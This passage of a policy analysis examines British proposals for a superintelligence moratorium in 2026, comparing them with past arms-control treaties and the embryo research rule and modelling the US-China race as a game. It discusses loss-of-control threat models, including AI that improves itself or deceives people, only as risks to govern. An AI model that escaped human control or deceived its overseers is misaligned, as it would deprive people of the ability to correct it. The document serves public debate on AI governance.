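At the UN General Assembly the same month, Burnham promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". In January, Lloyd had questioned whether superintelligence was achievable.

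Narayan compared his task with the early regulation of factories. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them across thousands of mills. He concluded that a government needs expertise as well as laws, and cited AISI as an example. The comparison also weakens his case, because the factory inspectors had a law to enforce, whereas AISI has plenty of experts but no power to make a company do anything. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say what circumstances would require legislation.

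Two parliamentary committees thought it already was. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action. The committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, not superintelligence, but it too criticised the emphasis on the point of use, because that emphasis lets powerful developers pass their liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems.

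Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to Hunt's concerns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, which identified ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI. The government had no statutory power to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no "power to stop". With a power to stop, officials could halt a particular project when they saw a danger and let others continue, whereas a moratorium would prevent anyone from starting. A minister who found Hunt's proposal too sweeping might accept a power to stop, and could use it to halt a project that was approaching superintelligence if officials noticed in time.

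The next day Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a Commons debate on the risks of advanced AI. It was a backbench business debate, in which MPs outside the government choose the subject and ministers do not have to act on the result. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake planned to ask for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", binding rules for the most powerful systems, and British leadership through the G20. All three resemble Hunt's requests, though Hunt's moratorium would go further than restrictions.

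Lake called it the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. This seems to conflict slightly with *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026), which reported on 26 October that Lake would speak on the same subject in a Commons debate that evening. Perhaps the October debate had a broader topic. Either way, MPs took up the question about ten months after the Lords.

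The government still sounded cautious on 27 November, when the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore answered a question about its plans for the G20. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records his reply that Britain wanted coordinated action on the most critical risks "to drive adoption and enable growth". He promised details after the G20 summit in Miami, but the prime minister gave some three days later.

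### Burnham's statement of 30 November

Burnham chose the Liaison Committee, where the heads of the Commons select committees question the prime minister. It was his first appearance there, and Sobel was one of the MPs present. Hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions the previous Friday, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday and received the warning letter from AISI's directors on the Sunday.

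Burnham told the MPs that he was "drawing a line in the sand" and that humans had to remain in control of the technology. According to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This is good evidence that criminals and hostile states are using AI more. It has little to do with superintelligence, since people directed those attacks with existing tools, and a moratorium would not have prevented them. The attack made AI urgent for Burnham, but the part of his statement that responds to Hunt is based on AISI's letter.

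The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" on which he wanted international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

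In the committee room, Burnham added that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, an idea the written version leaves out. Placing them there would go much further than AISI's present arrangements, in which a company decides what to show it.

Burnham hopes that the G20 will adopt these principles in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact". AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. Cabinet committees settle policy across departments, so as chair he can overrule objections from a business minister about investment or from the Treasury about cost. But the committee's job is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", and he could just as easily use it to speed up AI adoption.

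Hunt's campaign probably did not bring about the change. Burnham credited AISI, other leaders and the AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. "Even they are becoming worried that things are accelerating," he said, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This supports Hunt's view that companies caught in a race want somebody else to slow it down. Byrne thought the four principles echoed his committee's report, and two of them do resemble its recommendations on incident reporting and independent checks. The campaigners may have made the subject respectable in Parliament, but the government's own experts and the industry persuaded the prime minister to speak.

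### How much of Hunt's request Burnham met

Hunt's various requests, from his oral question to his article, can be set beside the statement one at a time.

| What Hunt asked for | What Burnham offered | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the danger of losing control seriously | A public warning about AI that builds itself without human control | Yes |
| Start talking to other countries about safety controls | Talks through the G20, with AISI's expertise on offer to other governments | Yes |
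| Have Britain take the lead | A compact named after a British city, under Britain's presidency | Yes, if others take part |
| Seek an international agreement on superintelligence | An agreement on general principles for AI | Partly |
| Let development proceed only if it is safe and controllable | A principle that humans must always keep control | In words |
| Regulate the most powerful models | Requests to companies to be transparent and work with AISI | No |
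| Halt the development of superintelligence | Nothing | No |
| Let beneficial uses flourish | A principle that AI should be a force for good | Yes |

On 26 January, Hunt asked ministers to take the matter seriously and talk to other countries, and Burnham has done nearly all of this. He has not met Hunt's 29 January request for a moratorium.

Burnham says that humans must always retain control over AI systems. AISI's directors had just told him that nobody had reliable evidence that today's techniques could ensure this in much more capable systems. Together, these statements seem to imply that nobody should build such systems until the evidence exists, which is very close to what Hunt wants. Burnham did not draw that conclusion. He may regard the principle as a goal for developers rather than a condition they have to meet first. Nothing he announced would require a company to stop building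 its next model if it could not show that it would keep control of it.

Companies could also easily accept the guardrails without changing much. A company could report its incidents promptly and let experts inspect its work without slowing its progress towards superintelligence. Byrne raised this problem in the committee when he pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would really go along with the principles. Burnham replied that he had talked to them directly, which shows that they are willing to talk but not how they would respond to an inspector's order to stop, which British inspectors have no power to give.

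Burnham's caution is understandable as diplomacy. The word "guardrails", which he borrowed from President Trump, is much more likely to keep the United States in negotiations than "moratorium", and a prime minister who opened by demanding a halt might find himself negotiating alone. Neville-Jones had given the same reason in January for not expecting a moratorium soon. But this does not explain why, more than two years after Labour's manifesto, the government has not introduced the binding rules it promised for companies in Britain, since it needs only Parliament's agreement to do so.

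Ministers say they will legislate when necessary, but according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, AISI's directors warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham promised to pass, will require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but it will not require AI companies to tell anyone that their models have begun to improve themselves.

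## What earlier treaties and the embryo research rule show

Both Hunt's moratorium and the looser agreement Burnham wants depend on rival states accepting limits on a technology they value. Hunt argues that they might, because they have done so before. He cites five treaties in his article, some to show that enemies can agree in bad times and others to show that Britain is good at negotiating. In the Lords debate, Lord Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

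The durations below run from the first serious talks to the day each treaty took effect. The starting point is partly a matter of judgment, especially for the Montreal Protocol.

| Treaty | First talks to entry into force | Who stayed out or left | How members check compliance | Britain's part | Was the thing already built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | 1980–1988, nearly 8 years | Only the superpowers negotiated; the US left in 2019 | On-site inspections until 2001, and satellites | Hosted US missiles and admitted Soviet inspectors | Yes |
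| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972–1997, 25 years | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | Declarations and inspections, including of civil industry | Worked on inspection rules | Yes, but it also covers future chemicals |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965–1970, about 5 years | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons | Helped negotiate it and kept its own weapons | Yes, but not by most members |
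| Ottawa landmine treaty | 1996–1999, about 2½ years | China, Russia and the US stayed out; five European states left | Members' own annual reports | Joined a Canadian-led effort | Yes |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2006–2014, 8 years | Russia and India stayed out; the US never ratified | Members' own annual reports | One of seven states that started it | Yes; it regulates sales |
| Montreal Protocol | 1986–1989, about 2 years (7 from the first ozone talks) | Nobody, by 2009 | Reported production and trade, and air measurements | Its scientists found the ozone hole | Yes |

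### The missile treaty

Hunt does not name the "landmark nuclear de-escalation treaty" of the 1980s, but only the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty fits. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to NATO.

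The INF Treaty is good evidence for Hunt's claim that enemies can agree, though the agreement came slowly. According to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, preliminary talks began in the autumn of 1980, the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, and no negotiations took place in 1984. The talks made progress only after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985.

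The way the two sides reached agreement is awkward for Hunt. In 1979 NATO decided both to offer talks and to put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. The Soviet Union eventually gave up its own missiles in return for the removal of the American ones. A government that used the same method with superintelligence would come close to building it to have something to trade away, and that is the race Hunt wants to stop.

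Hunt concedes that his precedents have "imperfections", but he does not mention that this treaty has collapsed. The United States first raised concerns about a new Russian missile in 2013 and formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, American intelligence believed that Russia had developed a banned weapon by combining two lawful kinds of test. It believed Russia had fired the missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and a shorter distance from a mobile one. Russia denied the accusation, and the right to inspect sites had lapsed in 2001. The United States withdrew in August 2019. President Trump had also complained about China's missiles, which the treaty had never covered.

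The dispute lasted six years, which is far too long for an agreement on a technology that changes in months. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence should also worry about the trick with the two tests, because a laboratory could divide a forbidden project into parts that are each legal.

Britain did not negotiate the treaty. The Americans insisted on a strictly bilateral deal that left out British and French weapons. Britain contributed by letting Soviet inspectors into the two American missile bases on its soil, Greenham Common and Molesworth. The inspectors had carried out eight inspections there by late 1990, according to Hansard, the official parliamentary record (*HC Deb 28 November 1990 vol 181 c444W*). Britain could help an agreement on AI similarly by opening its data centres to foreign inspectors, but it would be cooperating with a treaty that other countries had negotiated.

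### Chemical weapons and the 98 per cent

Hunt writes that 98 per cent of the world's nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The figure probably comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, but the OPCW uses it for the share of the world's *population* living under the treaty's protection. India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) applies the same figure to landmass and to the chemical industry in its *Status of Participation*.

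Hunt's version also happens to be about right. In August 2025 the convention had 193 members and four states had not joined, according to OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025), and 193 out of 197 is 97.97 per cent. His speech in January was less accurate. He told the Lords that "those agreements", which included the missile treaty, had been ratified by "over 98%" of nations, according to Parallel Parliament, but the missile treaty had two members when it took effect.

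The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest of Hunt's precedents. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, all of which had been destroyed by July 2023, according to NACWC. The convention's inspectors also routinely visit civilian chemical plants, and any agreement on AI would need similar inspections.

John Walker, a former head of arms control research at the Foreign Office, explains in his blog post *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022) that the treaty bans any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals that nobody has discovered yet. The treaty's lists of named chemicals only tell inspectors where to look. Drafters of a superintelligence ban could likewise combine a broad prohibition that does not go out of date with a separate list of things to inspect. But the treaty's broad prohibition depends on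 what a chemical's owner intends to do with it, whereas Hunt fears a superintelligence whose makers have good intentions.

The convention has not ended chemical warfare. Syria joined in 2013, declared a weapons programme and kept using chemical weapons, as investigators later proved, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Walker also cites Russia's attempts to kill a former spy and an opposition leader with novichok nerve agents. Treaties often survive such violations because each attack kills a limited number of people and the other members can respond afterwards. If Hunt is right about superintelligence, a single violation could leave them unable to respond.

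Britain does have a good claim to have helped the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations. It had abandoned its own chemical weapons in the 1950s, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 12 May 1986 vol 97 cc351-2W* (1986). In July 1986 it proposed a way round a deadlock over challenge inspections, in which one member demands to look at a suspicious site in another. Under the proposal, set out in Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 1986 vol 102 cc364-5W* (1986), a challenged state would have ten days to show that it was complying, normally by letting an international team investigate. In exceptional circumstances it could refuse direct inspection, provided it proved its compliance some other way. Britain then tested the method. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists British reports from 1990 and 1991 on practice inspections of government sites and civil chemical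 plants, including two held jointly with Germany.

This is the most convincing model for British leadership on AI, because it depended on technical work rather than power. AISI could do similar work. But the example also shows how slow such work can be. The minister who presented the 1986 proposal wanted a finished convention within a year. Negotiators agreed the text in September 1992, after the Cold War had ended, and it took effect in 1997. Britain decided to disarm first, but the superpowers kept their stockpiles for decades. That counts against Lord Browne's hope that other countries would soon follow a British ban on superintelligence.

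### Nuclear weapons

Most countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 gave up nuclear weapons they had never built. In that respect, it is closer to a ban on superintelligence than the missile treaty is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and far fewer states have nuclear weapons than experts feared in the early 1960s.

But they accepted the treaty as part of a bargain. Five states, including Britain, kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, and the rest got help with civil nuclear power. A superintelligence moratorium could not copy this bargain. If nobody can control the technology, no state can safely be allowed to have it, so the states closest to building it would have to give up the most.

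The treaty also allows any member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave too, and were debating it again in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). One analyst quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) thinks Iran is better off remaining a member while refusing inspections. Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, and inspectors have been unable to confirm where much of it is. A state could likewise remain in an AI agreement but close its data centres to inspectors, leaving other members unsure what it was doing there.

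Members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that members failed in May 2026 to agree on a final text for the third time in a row, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran. The five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The treaty survived, but that gives little reason to think 2026 was a good year to start another.

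The Foreign and Commonwealth Office once told Parliament that Britain played "a leading role" in implementing the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The ministry was describing its own work, but Britain was closely involved in both. Its influence over the nuclear treaty came largely from having nuclear weapons.

### Landmines and the arms trade

The Ottawa treaty is the best evidence that a ban can come quickly. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to write a treaty against anti-personnel mines. 122 states signed it in December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999. Canada managed this by not waiting for the great powers. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) notes that China, Russia and the United States all stayed out. Hunt credits Britain with "a central role" in the treaty, but Britain wanted to keep some types of mine until Labour won the 1997 election.

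For a long time the mine ban treaty seems to have influenced even the United States, which refused to join. After the treaty took effect, the United States used banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped making them, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, according to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Anyone who wants Britain to start with a coalition of willing states can fairly cite this record. But on 2 December 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy allowing much wider use of the mines.

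By then members were also leaving. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal that month because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, as Brussels Signal (2025) had reported they would. Four of these countries had just left when Hunt offered the treaty as a credit to Britain, and Poland left on the last day of the New Delhi summit. Hunt doesn't mention the withdrawals, which Abramson calls the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

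Ukraine could not leave, since the treaty does not let a state at war withdraw. It announced that it was "suspending" its obligations. The other members rejected this because the treaty does not allow suspension either. In 2025 mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the rise partly to new use and production.

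The five states left because they felt threatened by Russia, which the treaty did not bind. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence now describes mines as effective and rather cheap. Mines are a minor weapon, while a superintelligence that somebody believed they could control would be a decisive one, so states would be much more tempted to leave a moratorium. The landmine treaty still spares many people from mines laid by its members, even without Russia, but a moratorium without the United States or China would leave nearly all the danger in place.

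Britain's record is strongest on the Arms Trade Treaty. In 2006 it was one of seven countries that persuaded the UN General Assembly to start work on common rules for weapons sales, and the treaty took effect in December 2014. The treaty forbids exports that a government knows will be used for atrocities, and requires governments to assess the risk of other sales. It bans no weapons and has no inspectors. Britain helped start a global agreement without being a superpower, as Hunt wants it to do again, but it was asking for much less than a moratorium on superintelligence.

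### The ozone layer

Clement-Jones told the Lords that in 1987 "every country signed" the Montreal Protocol within two years. In fact, 46 countries signed it. The protocol took effect in January 1989, and it took until 2009 for every country to join. It is still an impressive success, and unlike the landmine treaty, it included the United States and the Soviet Union from the start.

The Montreal Protocol's success depended on conditions that may not apply to AI. Companies could see substitutes coming for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so governments were not asking anyone to give up refrigeration. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile, and later paid poorer members to switch. The protocol also began with partial cuts and tightened them as the evidence improved. A moratorium could copy the trade restrictions. Narrower AI systems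 could substitute for superintelligence only to the extent that they provide its promised benefits, which Hunt assumes they can.

Britain's government was at first one of the more reluctant in Europe to restrict ozone-depleting chemicals, partly because it had a large chemical company to protect. Britain's main contribution was scientific. In 1985 researchers at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. AISI is the nearest equivalent to the Survey today, but it has to estimate the effects of systems that do not exist, rather than measure damage that has already happened.

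### Limits set in advance

None of these six treaties stopped everyone from building something that did not yet exist. Hunt does not use closer precedents, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, though the weapons and the rockets already existed.

The pause in nuclear testing is closer still to what he is asking for. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they were still negotiating a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Two years later the three signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground, and it took effect within about two months. So Britain has already helped to lead a moratorium on a dangerous technology, but it took part because it had its own hydrogen bombs to stop testing. France did not take part and exploded its first bomb during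 the pause.

Hunt's main example of a rule made in advance is domestic. In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider human fertilisation and embryology. According to Parallel Parliament, Hunt told the Lords that its work on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) helped set a global standard "long before the scientific developments made it possible". This is wrong about IVF itself. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in July 1978, four years before the committee existed. Warnock reported in 1984, Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and a licensing authority began work in 1991, more than a decade after Brown's birth.

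The committee did look ahead on embryo research, recommending that nobody keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Around the fifteenth day an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, and can no longer split into twins. Hunt repeated a claim by Baroness Harding that embryos could survive for only two days when the committee made its recommendation. That is an understatement, since the IVF pioneers had reported in 1971 that they had grown embryos to the blastocyst stage, at five or six days. But nobody got near 14 days until 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

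So the limit was in place for about three decades before it stopped an experiment. It worked partly because it is easy to apply, since an inspector can count the days and everyone knows the limit in advance. Nobody has found a number like that for AI. The rule also offered a compromise when many MPs wanted to ban embryo research altogether, and it gave scientists a stable law to work under. Hunt is right that Britain's fertility research benefited.

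The spread of the 14-day limit on embryo research does not show that other countries would accept a treaty on superintelligence. Several countries adopted the limit through their own laws and guidelines, without international inspectors. They had little reason to race, because growing embryos past 14 days brings no military advantage. If another country allowed it, embryos in British laboratories would still be protected. Superintelligence differs in both respects, since states may expect to gain power from it and a disaster abroad could reach Britain.

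The embryo research rule is better evidence for writing laws early. Britain could define a limit on AI research and give an inspector power to enforce it before any company reaches that limit, as it did for embryo research. Clement-Jones told the debate that a Lords committee recommended Warnock's approach for AI eight years ago, but no government followed the advice. Even the embryo rule took eight years to become law after the appointment of Warnock's committee. In the meantime, two medical bodies ran a voluntary licensing scheme, rather as AISI now tests models by agreement.

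The 14-day limit has also come under pressure now that scientists can keep embryos alive that long in the lab. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket objection to going past 14 days, and in 2024 Britain's regulator proposed a limit of 28 days. A moratorium meant to last until superintelligence is safe is likely to face similar pressure once companies are close to building it.

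### Whether a treaty could come in time

If serious talks opened in January 2027, during Britain's G20 presidency, an agreement would take effect in mid-2029 at the speed of the landmine treaty, in autumn 2034 at the speed of the missile treaty, and in 2052 at the speed of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many of the forecasts described earlier give superintelligence a substantial chance of arriving before 2030. Of the treaties in the table, only those on landmines and ozone took effect quickly enough to meet that date, and the landmine treaty did so without the three most powerful states.

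A new treaty need not take as long as these did. Most of the negotiators had no deadline, and the missile talks were suspended for more than a year. A small group of states could agree on a pause first and write the treaty afterwards, as the nuclear powers did in 1958. Informal pauses can last a long time. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect, yet China told the 2026 review conference that it honours its commitment not to test, as Flatoff and Kimball report. The weakness of this arrangement was also clear at the conference, where the United States accused China of having carried out a secret test in 2020.

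### What scholars say about the comparison

Scholars of arms control mostly find the comparison with older weapons useful but consider AI a hard case. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that the success of arms control has depended on whether states wanted a limit and could make it work. States are readier to give up a weapon they find horrible and not very useful. Most modern armies see chemical weapons that way, but governments want AI for almost everything.

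In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why a technology with civilian uses can be hard to control. The difficulty depends on how easily an inspector can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to see a great deal to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and that much access exposes other secrets when the technology is everywhere. Missiles of the kind banned in 1987 were easy to recognise and had no civilian use. Advanced AI is hard to control on both counts, because the same chips can train a medical model or a superintelligence, and an inspector checking which might learn a company's most valuable methods. Lord Markham made a rougher version of this argument when he objected in the Lords that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme.

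Matthijs Maas is more hopeful in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). He argues that nuclear weapons spread more slowly than expected partly because norms against them took hold, and that organised groups of experts helped bring about arms control. His argument supports Hunt and ControlAI's effort to persuade governments. But the nuclear experts could point to Hiroshima, and they agreed on what a bomb would do. AI researchers still disagree about whether superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and Hunt is asking governments to act before any comparable disaster.

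## Bringing in other countries and the companies

Canada got its landmine treaty without the great powers, but a moratorium on superintelligence would need both the United States and China. Each government would want to know whether the other would really stop, and whether stopping would be worthwhile if it did. The second question is more basic, because no assurance about a rival will persuade a government to pause if it would rather keep building even after the rival has stopped.

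### The race as a game

Suppose two states each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to pause work on superintelligence or race to build it. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If both pause, each gets 3, because both are safe and still have ordinary AI. If both race, each gets 1, because both run the risk and neither gains much over the other. A state that pauses alone gets 0 and is at its rival's mercy. The disagreement is about what a state gets by racing alone.

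Suppose a state that races while the other pauses gets 4, because the first superintelligence brings a decisive advantage. If both pause, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, and a state that pauses while the other races gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, because a state that fully trusted its rival to pause would still do best by racing.

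Now say that racing alone pays only 2, because an uncontrolled system harms its builder too. A state that is sure its rival will pause should pause as well, since 3 is better than 2. A state that is sure its rival will race should still race. In between, the choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other side pauses:

*pausing pays 3p*

*racing pays 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p*

Pausing is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. In this version a treaty can work, because each side wants to keep it as long as it expects the other to.

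Hunt's claim that no nation has an interest in losing control of its own military systems assumes the second version. Lord Markham assumed the first version when he told the Lords that whoever built superintelligence first would probably win everything. So did President Trump when he told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

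Which version is right depends on how likely the builder is to lose control and how bad that would be. If success is worth 4 and losing control is worth −6, a 20 per cent chance of losing control lowers the average to 2. Below 10 per cent, the average stays above 3 and racing is always better. But if losing control is worth −96, even a 2 per cent chance lowers the average to 2. These values are invented, but they show why people who roughly agree on the probability can still disagree about racing. Lord Strasburger, who thought even a 1 per cent risk unthinkable, in effect gave the disaster a very large negative value.

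The table also slightly understates Hunt's case. If a single uncontrolled system would kill everyone, a state gains nothing by building a second one, so the payoff when both race should fall to 0 as well. Pausing would then never be the worse choice, however little a state trusted its rival.

Hunt has a harder problem when the two governments disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose Beijing thinks that racing alone is worth 2 and Washington thinks it is worth 4. Beijing should expect Washington to race, and its best response is to race too, even though it believes superintelligence is dangerous. Hunt therefore needs both governments to accept the danger, and each to know that the other does.

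An outside country could still help. Good evidence about loss of control would lower a government's estimate of what it could gain by racing alone, and a reliable way to check compliance would raise *p*. Penalties might work even on a government that dismissed the danger. If other countries could impose penalties worth 2 on any state that raced alone, its payoff would fall from 4 to 2.

### The United States

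Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. On 13 September, the day after the heads of several leading AI companies called for one, he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that some guardrails were possible but gave no details, and argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

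A reasonable version of that last argument is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to work on safety that it wouldn't have in a close race. But this holds only if the country uses its lead to slow down, and Trump said he wanted to keep the lead.

His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took the same position at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. Instead, he offered allies a share in the technology's benefits, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

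A week later the White House reached its own agreement with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord at least commits the administration to the idea that these companies need checking. A British negotiator could build on that to ask for outside audits, but it would be little help in asking for a halt.

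The accord's title could cause confusion because Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence". He thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. His government's testing body, AISI's American counterpart, also has the phrase in its name. An American official who uses the term as Trump does might think Hunt's moratorium is meant to stop the whole industry. Any British draft would need to define the term in its first line, or it might be better to avoid the term.

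### The Sanders and Casar bill

The main American proposal for a ban comes from the president's opponents. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in Congress, published a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing it.

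Sanders and Casar's permanent ban goes further than Hunt's moratorium and might also take effect sooner. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. This threshold is much lower than the one Hunt's supporters usually have in mind, and a court might decide that some models on sale in 2026 already met it.

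Like ControlAI's British draft, the American bill covers precursors. Roll Call lists among them the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements, and the sponsors' summary also lists export controls as a way to stop superintelligence abroad. If the United States passed this bill, it would be asking Britain to join a ban, so Hunt would not need to persuade the Americans.

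The bill has little chance of passing soon. Republicans controlled Congress when it appeared, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) called it unlikely to pass, noting that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections improves its chances only slightly. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to start again. Trump could veto whatever they passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

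Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports Sanders and Casar's proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking the subject seriously but wanted something "more measured". Casar told reporters that some critics, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. They fear that the United States would be the only country to pause. But other countries are unlikely to sign an agreement that the United States has shown no willingness to keep, so someone has to act first.

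The bill could matter more after Trump leaves office. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that the bill's backers see it as a priority for possible presidential candidates as well as for Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. If a Democrat won in 2028 and adopted the policy, the United States could support a ban from January 2029, but superintelligence may arrive before then.

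Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a smaller request that Britain could support now. Such an agreement would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, but a later moratorium would need the same inspectors.

### China

China's public statements are closer to Burnham's than America's are. On 15 September its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports that he supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI. When President Xi visited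 Washington later that month, he too said AI must develop under human control.

But none of this amounts to support for a halt. When the American executives proposed slowing down, Guo warned against "fear-mongering", confrontation and vicious competition, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports. He had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei had argued in the same appeal that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security, and he wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips. The Chinese government could see a slowdown on those terms as an attempt to keep China behind the United States.

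That is a serious obstacle to any moratorium. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A halt would freeze that gap. China might reasonably ask for better access to chips in return for stopping, but those chips would also let it catch up faster if the agreement collapsed. Hunt does not discuss what either side would want in exchange for a pause, although the missile treaty he cites depended on an exchange.

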